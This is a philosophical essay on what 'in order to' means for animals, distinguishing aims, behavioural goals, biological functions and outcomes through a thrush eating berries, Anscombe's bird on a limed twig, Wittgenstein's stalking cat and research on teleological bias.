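# Do animals eat in order to digest? Aims, functions and outcomes in animals and machines

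## What "in order to" can mean when a bird eats a fruit

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, "end") accounts for something by an end it serves. For example, people have lungs in order to breathe, a cook sharpens a knife in order to slice onions, and a thrush pecks at a berry in order to eat it. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists have long argued over which of these explanations are literally true of creatures that cannot report their purposes, and whether any are true of plants or machines. These questions are hard partly because "in order to" has several uses that speakers rarely distinguish.

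A thrush pecks at a berry on a shrub, tugs it loose and swallows it, shaking the branch as it tugs. Its gut digests the pulp, and the bird later passes the seed some distance away, where it may sprout. All of this follows from the peck, but "the thrush pecked in order to shake the branch" sounds false, "in order to swallow the berry" sounds true, and "in order to digest the pulp" is hard to judge. "In order to plant a shrub" sounds absurd as a claim about the thrush, although something close to it seems right about the fruit. Whether "in order to" fits depends on the result and on whether the purpose belongs to the bird, its digestive system or the plant.

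### Four readings

An *aim* is a result that the individual itself pursues, guided by what it perceives or knows. In this sense, the thrush pecked in order to get the berry if the sight of the berry drew it along the twig and guided its bill. If the thrush was trying to get an insect on the berry's skin, getting the berry was not its aim, even though it got the berry.

A *behavioural goal* is the state towards which a behaviour tends despite disturbances, whether or not a mind is involved. Suppose the wind moves the berry, the thrush misses, and it pecks again at a corrected angle. If it keeps correcting its aim under many disturbances, having the berry in its bill is a behavioural goal. An observer could establish this by pulling the twig with a string and watching whether the thrush adjusts, without any theory of what birds think.

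A *biological function* is the effect of a trait or behaviour that explains why natural selection kept it. In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff offer a working definition of this kind, in which a trait's functions are those of its effects that helped organisms with that trait to survive and reproduce. Because functions depend on past effects, they can go unfulfilled in the present. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, gives the example of the male American alligator, which performs a water dance for courtship even when no female responds.

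An *outcome* is anything that a behaviour brings about, whether or not it is also an aim, a goal or a function.

| Result of the peck | Aim of the thrush? | Behavioural goal? | Biological function? | Outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thrush swallows the berry | Very likely | Yes, if the bird corrects its misses | Yes, of pecking at fruit | Yes |
| The gut digests the pulp | Open | Not shown by the corrected pecks | Yes, of the gut and of eating | Yes |
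| The seed lands away from the shrub | No sign of it | No | Yes, of the plant's fleshy fruit, but not of the peck | Yes |
| The branch shakes | No | No | No | Yes |

Claims about the seeds need the most care because they involve two organisms with separate evolutionary histories. Selection kept fruit-eating in thrushes because it fed them, and kept fleshy fruit in the shrub because animals that ate the pulp carried the seeds away. So "the plant bears sweet pulp in order to spread its seeds" can be true as a claim about function. But "the thrush eats the berry in order to spread the seeds" is false unless "in order to" merely reports an outcome.

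Some philosophers would object even to the sentence about the plant. Fred Dretske, whom Bauer quotes, discussed botanists who wrote that a plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske thought the phrase was unjustified, because the plants would change colour whether or not any pollinator came. He held that purposeful action requires thought that controls the behaviour. Those who take purposes in nature literally usually reply by pointing either to a history of selection or to an organisation that keeps producing an effect despite disturbance. Bauer, who is on their side, concedes that neither reply is enough. An opponent can accept every fact about selection and still regard "in order to" as a useful figure of speech. For Bauer, the central question is whether nature contains real standards, so that an organ or a behaviour can literally fail at something rather than merely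 have one effect instead of another.

In the case of the thrush and the shrub, the two sides disagree only about whether the phrase "in order to" fits where there is no thought. They agree about what selection did with fleshy fruit, and that shrubs have no thoughts about birds. Dretske's objection does bring out a real difference, however. This particular plant's success does not help explain its change of colour; only its ancestors' successes do. An aim, by contrast, has to affect what the individual that has it does now.

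### The grammar of purpose clauses

In the simplest kind of purpose clause, an agent is the subject of both verbs. In "The thrush leaned out in order to reach the berry", the thrush both leans and reaches, and most listeners will take reaching the berry to be its aim.

Other purpose clauses have no agent. People say "the heart beats in order to pump blood" without supposing that the heart has a goal. Such a sentence still makes a definite claim, because it identifies one of an organ's regular effects as its function. Hearts also make sounds and take up room in the chest, as Bauer notes in a discussion that draws on the philosopher Larry Wright, but "the heart beats in order to make a thumping noise" is false, however regularly the noise occurs.

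Some infinitives report only a result. "He woke to find the house empty" does not give his reason for waking. Adding "in order" makes the sentence nonsensical or gives it a different and rather odd meaning, and so does moving the infinitive to the front: "To find the house empty, he woke." The same is true of "the thrush flew off, only to hit a window". So in careful English, a bare "to" can introduce a mere outcome, but "in order to" cannot.

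The grammar of a sentence often doesn't show whether it describes an aim or a function. Allen and Bekoff observe that biologists who report data seldom write "the function of X is Y" and tend to make the same claim with an infinitive. Their example is a textbook hypothesis about black-headed gulls: "Parents remove white eggshells to protect their young." Because the subject is an animal and the verb names an action, the sentence looks like a report of the parents' aim, but Allen and Bekoff read it as a claim that the function of removing eggshells is to protect offspring. "The thrush eats in order to digest" has the same form. A physiologist may mean it as a truism about the function of eating, while a listener may take it as a surprising claim about the thrush's mind.

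Paraphrase helps a little in telling goals from functions. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha points out that a behaviour's goal can usually be restated as the animal's goal. For example, if the goal of swallows' migration is to reach warmer climes, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Claims about function can't always be restated this way, and some things that have functions, such as a stag's antlers, can't sensibly be said to have goals at all.

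A more reliable way to tell the readings apart is to replace one description of a result with another and see whether the sentence stays true. Suppose a researcher injects a berry with a tracer that a thrush can neither see nor taste, and the thrush pecks at the berry and swallows it. The thrush pecked in order to swallow the berry, but not in order to swallow the berry with the tracer in it, even though both descriptions fit the same act of swallowing. The aim sentence becomes false because it concerns what steered the bird, and a feature the bird could not detect did not steer it. (The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the related point that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another.) A sentence about the outcome stays true after the replacement, because the peck did result in the thrush swallowing the berry with the tracer in it.

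Claims about function also depend on how things are described, but for a different reason. The description has to identify what made the difference to survival and reproduction. Selection may have favoured red fruit because it attracted animals that carry seeds. It would be strange to say that selection favoured red fruit because it attracted the birds on Christmas cards, even if those birds are the ones that carry the seeds.

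Two results of a behaviour can also be confused because they occur together. Wright's example, which Okasha takes up, is freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which can be tested with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue but that the plankton probably benefit from something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. The distinction between goal and function still holds, because "The plankton sink in order to keep the light constant" can be true of the behaviour's goal but false of its function, and the reverse can be true of "The plankton sink in order to avoid predators."

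Wright also held that a function may lie further down the causal chain than the goal. Okasha is less convinced. If a behaviour leads to a goal, and the goal leads to a consequence that helps the organism, then the goal helps the organism too, and calling only one of them "the" function is partly a matter of convention. By this reasoning, the thrush's pecking can have the function of getting food into the bird and also of getting it digested. This doesn't show that the bird aims at digestion.

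### Immediate causes and evolutionary explanations

Biologists can explain why thrushes eat berries in two ways. The proximate explanation covers the immediate causes of the behaviour, such as the bird's hunger, the look of ripe fruit and what the bird has learned about this shrub. The ultimate explanation covers evolution: birds that ate such fruit got energy from it and left more descendants. A full account of the behaviour needs both.

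An aim, if the thrush has one, is among the immediate causes of its behaviour. A behavioural goal also concerns how the behaviour works at present, though it need not involve a mind. A function belongs to the evolutionary explanation. Confusion arises when someone offers an evolutionary explanation as an account of what moves the animal. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and we might say they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha finds this implausible as an account of immediate causes, because the bee's nervous system is too simple, its behaviour is too rigid, and it is acting on hormonal impulses. The statement is acceptable as a way of giving the evolutionary explanation, provided readers remember that "want" stands in for a function.

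Humans also have aims that differ from biological functions, so the gap between the two does not depend on having a simple nervous system. Reproduction is one function of sexual desire, but a couple who use contraception are trying not to reproduce. People also have many aims, such as completing a stamp collection, that natural selection never specifically favoured.

### Three contexts in which biologists attribute goals

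According to Okasha, biologists talk about goals in three different contexts, and a claim that is sound in one may be unsound in another.

One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about apparent purpose in living things, covering the growth of embryos and the regulation of body temperature as well as behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is directed at a goal if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there, as when a salmon returns to the stream of its birth. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two marks that an observer could see. Plasticity means that the system can reach the endpoint by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it makes internal adjustments when something pushes it off course. Nagel's account is close to what "behavioural goal" means here. Okasha doubts that either proposal works as a general theory, because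 genomes are too responsive to their surroundings to count as fixed programs, and observable behaviour doesn't settle which goal a system has. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl reaches the same endpoint from many starting points, but few people would say it has a goal. The thrush has too many candidate goals: its foraging reliably leads to a berry in the bill, food in the gut and a supply of energy, and the pecking alone doesn't show which of these is *the* goal. Okasha tentatively suggests that if such processes form a real kind at all, they are probably united by an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process, though this representation need not be conscious.

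Cognitive ethologists, who study animal minds in relation to behaviour, debate whether animals have aims in the full sense, with behaviour that comes from states resembling beliefs and desires. Carolyn Ristau studied piping plovers, which feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. She found that the display varies closely with the intruder's position and movement, and concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Okasha thinks some animals probably have goals of this kind, because humans have them and other species share much of our ancestry and neurophysiology. He contrasts the plover with the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey. The spider seems to survey the ground before it sets off, and it keeps going when the prey is out of sight. This looks very much like planning, but experiments traced the route to a simple rule about horizontal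 lines in the spider's field of vision. Okasha does not expect anyone to find a complete set of behavioural criteria for telling the two kinds of case apart, and thinks some judgement will always be necessary.

Evolutionary biologists describe organisms as if they were rational agents whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce, using the vocabulary of aims to talk about function. Although biologists already have the word "function", Okasha defends the agent idiom on the grounds that a goal belongs to a whole organism, while each function belongs to a single trait. The idiom therefore makes sense only when an organism's traits work toward the same goal. They usually do, but an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is an exception. It climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The climbing benefits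 the fluke, which needs the sheep to complete its life cycle, rather than the ant.

The thrush with a seed in its gut is in a milder version of the ant's position, because part of what its behaviour achieves can be explained only by how that effect benefited another species. Unlike the ant, the thrush gets a meal, which makes it easy to confuse the two explanations and attribute to the bird a function that belongs to the plant.

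### How readily people accept purpose explanations

People readily slip between these readings. In *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, Varella (2018) reviews thirteen earlier classifications of purpose-related thinking and arranges them into four stances an observer can take: towards physical events, designed things, agents with basic goals, and agents with beliefs. Varella thinks the last three are easily triggered where they do not apply. For example, light wind and thin sheets of melting ice move stones across Death Valley, but the stones leave long, nearly straight tracks, as though they were heading somewhere.

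The best-known experiment on this tendency tested physical scientists, who ought to be resistant to it. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations true or false. Some had about three seconds per sentence, and others had no time limit. Undergraduates and members of the public of similar age to the scientists did the same. One of the sentences the researchers counted as unwarranted was very close to the present example: "Birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate." The scientists accepted 14 percentage points more of the unwarranted sentences under time pressure, compared with a difference of 3 points on control sentences. They accepted fewer than the comparison groups overall, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars.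 Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency without removing it. *Means to an end*, a later study of moral judgement, also found that people accepted more such sentences under time pressure.

The evidence that people accept more unwarranted purpose sentences when hurried looks solid, but it is less clear what this reveals about their underlying beliefs. Roberts, Handley and Polito, in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, ran the procedure with 273 people recruited online, and kept 100 in each condition after excluding those who made too many errors or ran out of time too often. Participants with no time limit correctly rejected 62 per cent of the unwarranted purpose sentences, while those given 3.2 seconds for each rejected 45 per cent. But hurried participants were also worse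 at rejecting plainly false sentences, such as the claim that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark, rejecting 86 per cent of them rather than 95. That drop is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the spread of people's scores (1.03 standard deviations against 0.79). The same pattern appeared in a second study with undergraduates. Hurry may simply make people say "true" more often to things that are false. Unhurried participants also took no longer to reject a purpose sentence than to accept one, although they should have if rejection meant overcoming a first impulse.

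The criticism doesn't undermine one of these results. Even with no time limit, people accepted more than a third of the unwarranted purpose sentences, but only about one in twenty of the plainly false ones. Something makes "birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate" far more acceptable than the sentence about doorbells.

Participants may press "true" for different reasons. One may think that birds mean to help. Another may know that fleshy fruit evolved because animals carried seeds, and accept the sentence as a loose way of saying so. A third may have noticed only that birds carry seeds and that the seeds then sprout. The first has an aim in mind, the second a function (of the fruit, not of the bird) and the third an outcome, but a choice between "true" and "false" doesn't distinguish them. Even if every participant had an aim in mind, the experiment would have measured what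 people believe about the thrush, not whether the thrush has that aim. The bias is no evidence against animal aims either: people who see too much purpose in stones and rivers can still be right about the cook with the knife. What the thrush is after depends on what controls its behaviour, and to find that out someone has to change what its pecking brings and see whether the pecking changes too.

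## A bird lands on a twig: intention without language

Changing what a bird gets by pecking can reveal its aim only if birds can have aims, and some philosophers deny that they can. Their doubts centre on *intention*, the aim with which someone does something. People can usually say what they intend, and philosophers have learned much of what they know about intention by studying how people answer when asked why they are doing something. Birds can't answer that question, but Elizabeth Anscombe still held that animals have intentions. She used the examples of a bird on a sticky twig and a cat stalking a bird to explain how, and philosophers still argue about both.

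### One landing, two descriptions

Anscombe's view is surprising because speech plays such a large part in her account of human action. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Suppose someone asks a man at a pump why he is moving his arm up and down. If he answers "to fill the tank", he is moving it intentionally. If he answers "I didn't know I was doing that", he isn't, at least under that description.

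The qualification matters because one action can have many true descriptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, in the article *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the man may be pumping water, clicking out a steady rhythm and making a funny shadow on the rock behind him, all at once. His action may be intentional *under the description* "pumping water" but not under "making a funny shadow". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who in a single act struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

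Anscombe thought that a human agent's own knowledge of what he is doing settles which descriptions of his action are the intentional ones, and that this knowledge includes being able to state them. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, points out that this seems to imply that animals never act intentionally, since they can't describe anything. Anscombe rejected that conclusion and thought the people who pressed it on her were confused, but Marcus thinks they had found a real puzzle.

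Anscombe answers them in "Under a Description" (1979), reprinted in her *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*. She imagines a bird landing on a twig to peck at bird-seed. The twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird wants to land on the twig, but it does not want to land on a twig smeared with bird-lime.

Anscombe reasons that the bird lands only once, so "landing on the twig" and "landing on a twig with bird-lime on it" are two true descriptions of the same event. Only the first describes what the bird wanted, so the landing was intentional under that description and unintentional under the other. The bird doesn't need to produce either description or think about descriptions at all. People who talk about the bird produce them, and what the bird wanted determines which one captures its intention. As she puts it, "That the bird is not a language-user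 has no bearing on this."

Anscombe suspected that her critics imagined the description as written down inside the agent. The phrase "under a description" may encourage that picture, because it can sound as though a landing-under-a-description were a special thing the bird performed. She replied that the phrase goes with the word "intentional", not with "landing". Similarly, a woman can draw one salary as a teacher and another as a town councillor without being two women. A landing can be intentional under one description and not under another without contradiction, just as Socrates can be taller than Theaetetus but not taller than Plato.

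The example leaves open how much the bird noticed. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, distinguishes a bird that has no idea bird-lime exists from one that sees some odd-looking stuff on the twig and lands anyway. The first bird is like the thrush that swallowed an undetectable tracer with its berry. The second is closer to another of Anscombe's examples, a man who knows the water he is pumping will poison the people in the house but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe doubted that a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. A bird can't say what it intends, so an observer has to go by other things, such as whether it would have picked a clean twig that was just as near.

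Anscombe also separated the bird's aims from its beliefs. If the bird landed on the twig to peck at the seed, it is natural to add that it thought landing there was a way to get the seed. She thought we can say this if we can also say that a bird thinks it can escape by flying towards daylight coming through a pane of glass. She granted that someone might object to ascribing such thoughts to a bird. But this would be an objection to moving from aims to beliefs, and it wouldn't affect the claim that the bird meant to land on the twig but not on the lime.

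### What makes it stalking

In section 47 of *Intention*, Anscombe explained why people apply the word "intention" to animals. They describe something an animal is doing and then what else it is doing by doing that. A cat, for example, stalks a bird by crouching and slinking along with its whiskers twitching. "Crouching and slinking" is close to a report of bodily movements, while "stalking" includes a purpose that those movements serve. The man at the pump likewise pumps water by moving his arm.

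A wider description is not enough on its own. In the passage Marcus quotes, Anscombe adds that the cat perceives the bird and that it behaves in a certain way if it catches the bird. If someone asks why the cat is slinking like that, the answer is that it is stalking that bird: "see, its eye is fixed on it." The thrush meets the same conditions. It is getting a berry by gripping the twig, leaning and jabbing. It has the berry in view, and it swallows the berry when it comes loose.

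### Wittgenstein's cat

Anscombe took the example of the cat from her teacher Ludwig Wittgenstein in order to disagree with him. In section 647 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and answered, "Look at a cat when it stalks a bird." He was arguing against the idea that an intention is a private experience, such as a particular sensation that comes with each one. We can tell what the cat intends by watching how it moves, without investigating its inner states.

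Anscombe agreed that the cat has an intention but denied that its movements express it. In her comparison, a car that stalls is about to stop, but it would be odd to say that the stalling expresses this. Emotions have natural expressions, but she held that only conventional signs express an intention. These are mostly words, but she also counted bodily movements with a conventional meaning.

Mikel Burley, whose view Richter discusses, traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in the word "expression". On his view, a cat can display its intention but can't choose to reveal it. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, considers the philosopher Charles Taylor's similar distinction between a tired face, which lets other people see tiredness, and a welcoming smile, which communicates welcome. Aucouturier and Richter both find this kind of solution incomplete, because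 it doesn't explain why Anscombe treated intentions differently from emotions. She had no objection to saying that a frightened animal expresses fear, even though the animal doesn't choose to reveal it.

Richard Moran and Martin Stone, in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017), trace the difference to what a statement of intention does. Someone who says "I am happy" and is sad an hour later has made no mistake. But if someone says "I am going to catch the early train" and then doesn't catch it, she lied, changed her mind or failed, because her statement set a standard for what she did next. On this view, no natural behaviour could set such a standard. Aucouturier's own, related explanation is that a statement of intention describes something that has yet to happen, while a scream describes nothing.

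But animals also fail at what they try to do. Moran and Stone write in a footnote that a cat's movements indicate only what it goes on to do. Richter objects that a cat may go on to walk into a trap, when its movements beforehand indicated that it was after the bait. The bird on the limed twig also got something it did not want, although it had never said what it wanted.

Moran and Stone do think that animals have intentions. They say that human speakers choose the description of the bird that makes its behaviour intelligible given what it is seeking. Martin Gustafsson, in *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016), finds this circular, since what the bird is seeking is what we need to find out. A dog, unlike a person, can't correct a false account of what it is up to. Gustafsson argues that if only words can set the standard for a correct account, then nothing about the dog makes one account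 better than another, and animal intention becomes "a piece of anthropomorphic fiction".

Gustafsson would find the standard in the animal's biology. When we say that the bird means to peck at seed, we assume that pecking at seed is good for birds of its kind, and when we say that it didn't mean to land in lime, we assume that getting stuck hinders the aims it has as a bird of that kind. He also explains why Anscombe wouldn't call stalking an expression of intention. An expression has to be distinct from what it expresses. A person can announce an intention and do nothing about it, or announce one she doesn't have. The cat's intention to catch the bird exists only in its stalking, so the stalking can't be an expression of that intention.

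Richter accepts much of this but not the appeal to what is good for the species. An observer can see that a bird is pecking at seed without knowing what kind of bird it is. A dog may chase a ball, which does little for dogs, or try to eat chocolate, which can poison it. Unintentional results don't have to be harmful either. In Richter's example, a man uses the nearest cash machine, which happens to be the second ever installed in his city. He doesn't intentionally use the city's second cash machine, but using it does him no harm. Richter thinks we find out what an animal is trying to do mainly by looking. In a 2017 draft, *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals*, he thought that Anscombe and Wittgenstein could each be right relative to their different purposes. By 2020 he sided with Anscombe and found Wittgenstein's phrase potentially misleading, although he knew of nobody it had misled.

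The dog and the chocolate seem decisive against any account that ties an animal's aims tightly to its good. But looking to see what an animal is after works best when there are few alternatives, and less well when different aims would produce the same movements. The thrush, for example, might be after either the berry or an insect on the berry's skin. And someone who only looked would have credited the *Portia* spider with a plan. Richter allows for hard cases, such as a sea-eagle that started pecking at seed. It might be very hungry, brain-damaged or doing something else entirely, and some knowledge of biology would help us tell which.

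Part of the answer to Gustafsson's worry about arbitrariness is in Anscombe's remark about what the cat does if it catches the bird. An animal's later behaviour can count against a description. If the thrush picks off the insect and leaves the berry, "it was trying to get the berry" was probably the wrong description. So there is a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's speech or on what is good for thrushes. We can see this standard in what the bird corrects, what it settles for and when it stops.

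### Davidson's argument from language

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whose theory of action is the main rival to Anscombe's, had a more basic objection. In his theory, we explain an intentional action by a desire and a belief that together make it reasonable: the bird wants the seed and believes that landing on the twig will bring it within reach. A creature that has no beliefs therefore has no intentions either. Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. Castañón Schroder (2025), in *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

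1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, because it must grasp that what it believes could be true or false.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp the contrast between how it takes things to be and how they are.
3. Only communication in language supplies this contrast, because it confronts a speaker with other people's interpretations of a world they share.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

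Davidson thought we can explain what animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, while recognising that they don't have any. He saw no need for people to stop saying that a dog thinks its owner is at the door.

Many readers will accept that a creature needs language, or something close to it, to think about beliefs *as* beliefs. It is more doubtful that a creature needs the concept of a belief to have one. The philosopher John Searle, whose reply Castañón Schroder also sets out, imagines that the cat's bird has escaped into a tree. The cat can no longer see or smell it but waits below, ready to attack. Searle thinks this behaviour makes no sense unless the cat wants the bird and believes it is still up there. The belief is correct if the bird is in the tree and mistaken if it has flown. For this, the cat needs only some way of registering how things are and whether they are as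 it wants them to be, not the concepts of truth and falsity.

Castañón Schroder adds his own objection that language can serve as a standard of truth only because the people who use it already make claims they take to be true. If Davidson defines belief by this human practice, it is trivial that animals don't have it, but they may still have belief in some broader sense.

A defender of Davidson could answer that the waiting cat shows only that some trace of the bird is still guiding it, and that a trace is not a belief. That may be right, but the trace is still enough for an aim, because it persists when the bird is out of sight, guides the cat towards a particular place, and can lead the cat wrong. Anscombe's description of a bird landing on a twig may require even less. She held that we can't describe wanting and perceiving independently of each other, so a bird that wants to land on a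 twig must be able to perceive twigs, but it doesn't obviously have to grasp that its perception might be false.

Another worry about language concerns the words we use to describe an animal's thoughts. If a dog chases a squirrel up a tree, does it believe that a *squirrel* is up there? People think of squirrels as relatives of rats, but dogs know nothing of this. Daniel Dennett and others have used such cases to question whether ascribing beliefs to animals is scientifically useful. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, finds their arguments weak. Researchers can study which things dogs tell apart, then describe the dog's belief in a longer phrase that cancels the associations "squirrel" has for people. The same goes for the thrush and its berry. If the bird treats ripe berries and red beads alike, "it wants a berry" is too specific, and "it wants one of those small round red things" may be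 more accurate.

Allen also thinks it is a mistake to insist on a definition before doing the research. Chemists classified samples of gold by their colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atomic structure, and comparing the samples helped them improve the classification. In his view, language is one useful criterion for comparing minds, and philosophers can't settle how much depends on it without empirical research.

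### Does the bird know what it is doing?

Even if animals have intentions, human intentions may differ in kind. One possible difference is *practical knowledge*, Anscombe's term for the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing themselves. A woman writing a letter doesn't need to watch her hand to know that she is writing it. Anscombe compared this to the knowledge of someone who directs a building project without ever seeing the site. If all goes well, he knows what the builders are doing because he ordered it.

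Several philosophers reserve practical knowledge for humans. Marcus quotes a passage in which Matthew Boyle grants that animals are agents that pursue goals, but says that only rational creatures act intentionally. Boyle says they act knowingly, by exercising a power to determine which ends are worth pursuing. Gustafsson allows animals intentions but thinks practical knowledge comes with language. On his view, biological norms and the surrounding circumstances settle what an animal without language intends, whereas people can use language to set goals for themselves. Castañón Schroder thinks that practical knowledge unites the parts of a human action, while an animal's action gets its unity from our judgement about the animal's form of life.

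Marcus disagrees. He notes that Anscombe said the cat can't *express* knowledge of its own action, not that it has none, just as she said it can't express its intentions. He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on how we read her. A stalking cat slinks instead of scrambling, and keeps out of the bird's sight, because it is stalking. A creature can act in the light of a fact only if it knows that fact, so the cat must know that it is stalking.

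He contrasts the cat with the right ventricle of the heart, which pumps blood into the pulmonary artery in order to get it to the lungs. The ventricle has a function and can fail to perform it, but it doesn't pump blood into the artery even partly because it knows it is getting the blood to the lungs. If Marcus is right, the bird that slows and tilts as it nears the twig does so knowing that it is landing.

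The weak point is the word "because". The cat may keep low because it sees the bird and has an active aim of getting close to it. It isn't clear that the cat must also know that it is stalking. Marcus can reply that a creature has this knowledge simply because it is stalking, not through a further observation. But then "the cat knows it is stalking" adds little to "the cat is stalking, guided by what it sees". Marcus admits that the practical knowledge of animals remains puzzling.

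Marcus holds that animals cannot judge what is worth doing. A person can decide today to catch a mouse next week and then forget about mice until the day comes. An animal's aim, by contrast, exists only in what the animal does, Marcus argues, following Gustafsson, though this includes waiting, hiding and struggling against a restraint.

It also follows that people can fail their own aims in a way that animals can't. Marcus imagines a graduate student, Alan, who has to hand in his dissertation by morning to get the job he has always wanted. At three o'clock, in despair, he empties a pot of coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. He probably still wants the job and remembers that he needs the dissertation to get it, but he has lost sight of that aim. According to Marcus, a bird can't do this. If it believes that it has to land on the twig to get the seed, and makes no move to land,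 then it is not after the seed. It may waver, as a hungry bird does when a person stands too near the feeder, but it can't act against an aim that it still has.

This is a substantial claim about animals, and birds that store food for later might count against it. Marcus says he may be underestimating cats or other animals. He wants to distinguish two forms of agency, and he leaves open which creatures have which form.

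These views differ on the pecking bird. Boyle would say that it pursues the seed but doesn't peck intentionally, in the sense he reserves for rational creatures. Marcus thinks that if only humans had practical knowledge, it would be hard to avoid concluding that "intentional" means different things when applied to people and to cats. For Gustafsson, the bird means to get the seed partly because seed is good for such birds. But digesting the seed is at least as good for them as pecking at it, so the bird's good can't by itself settle which of the two it is after. Gustafsson also says that an animal needs the senses and other equipment to aim at particular things, and this requirement seems to be the main reason to count getting the seed, rather than digesting it, as the bird's aim.

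Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes instead between actions people do because they see a reason for them and actions that are reasonable even though the agent doesn't see why. Someone who notices that the last bus is about to leave may start running at once. There are good reasons to run, because she might reach the bus in time or the driver might see her and wait, but she need not have either in mind. She cares only about catching the bus. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective". Infants, dogs and rats act like this, and so do adults much of the time, so the distinction is not one between species.

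Butterfill uses the distinction to settle a dispute about what makes something an agent's reason. Suppose a man buys lilies to cheer up a friend. His reason might be that she likes lilies, or that she appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists, such as Davidson, say that which it is depends on the man's state of mind. Those he calls Teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, say that it depends on what has to be true for the action to achieve its purpose in the normal way. On this view, if buying lilies normally works because the recipient likes them, her liking them is his reason.

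Butterfill thinks each side is right about one kind of action. The Mentalist can't account for rats, which press levers purposively in experiments but probably can't think about reasons. The Teleologist can't account for a driver who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger while knowing that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose, but it is irrational because of a fact he is aware of, not because of a condition for its success.

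The bird on the twig fits the Teleologist's model well. It lands because landing there is a good way to get at the seed, and it doesn't have to appreciate that this is a reason. Landing on a twig normally works only if the bird can let go afterwards. The lime prevents this, so we can explain what has gone wrong without assuming that the bird has any beliefs about glue.

Of these accounts, Butterfill's requires the least of the bird while still treating its landing as purposeful, but it takes the purpose as given. The Teleologist starts from the premise that the man with the lilies intends to cheer up his friend, then works out which facts count as his reasons. Reasoning about the bird must likewise start from the premise that it is after the seed. A bird's gut must also work for pecking to feed it in the normal way. Digestion therefore helps explain why pecking succeeds, but that doesn't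 make it something the bird is after.

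## Does eating imply an aim of digesting?

The step from eating to digesting looks short when someone writes it out:

1. The thrush pecks at the berry in order to eat it.
2. Eating leads to digestion.
3. So the thrush pecks at the berry in order to digest it.

If the conclusion is about the thrush's aim, these premises don't support it. The second premise is only about an outcome, and the shaking of the branch is an outcome too. The argument is missing a premise that distinguishes digestion from such outcomes. This could be that digestion is the purpose of eating, that it is part of what "eating" means, or that an animal's ends are whatever keeps it alive.

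### A chain of purposes

One way to repair the argument is to replace "leads to" with another "in order to". The thrush pecks in order to eat, and it eats in order to digest, so it pecks in order to digest. Reasoning like this often works. If a cook sharpens a knife in order to slice onions, and slices onions in order to make soup, then she sharpens the knife in order to make soup.

But "the thrush pecks in order to eat" reports an aim, while "the thrush eats in order to digest" is easiest to accept as a claim about function. If the meaning of "in order to" changes partway through an argument, true premises can lead to a false conclusion. For example, the couple who use contraception might book a hotel room in order to have sex, and humans have sex in order to reproduce, but the couple didn't book it in order to reproduce.

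Michael Thompson's *The Representation of Life* helps show where the meaning changes by contrasting two answers to the question "why?" When someone asks why a man has stepped behind a pillar, the answer is that he is trying to avoid a professor to whom he owes a paper. This answer concerns one man's movements on one occasion, and it can be true even if the professor sees him. When someone dissecting a live frog asks why its heart is beating, the answer is that the beating circulates the blood. This answer concerns frogs in general, and the questioner would expect the same answer about another frog.

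Thompson points out that a general claim of the form "P in order that Q" entails Q. If a kind of plant has a certain type of blossom in order that insects will spread its pollen, then insects do spread its pollen. A statement about someone's intention does not entail that the intention is fulfilled. "This thrush is pecking in order to eat the berry" can be true even if the berry falls and the thrush never eats it. "Thrushes eat in order to digest" implies that thrushes do digest, but it remains true if a cat kills this thrush before it digests its food. The general claim is also not about what usually happens. In Thompson's example, it is true that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, even though most mayflies die long before they can breed.

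So the chain joins a claim about one bird's efforts to a claim about how thrushes live. Thompson thinks claims about how a kind of creature lives have nothing to do with natural selection, because they aren't hypotheses about the past. He disagrees here with those who define functions by their evolutionary history, but the chain changes its meaning on either view.

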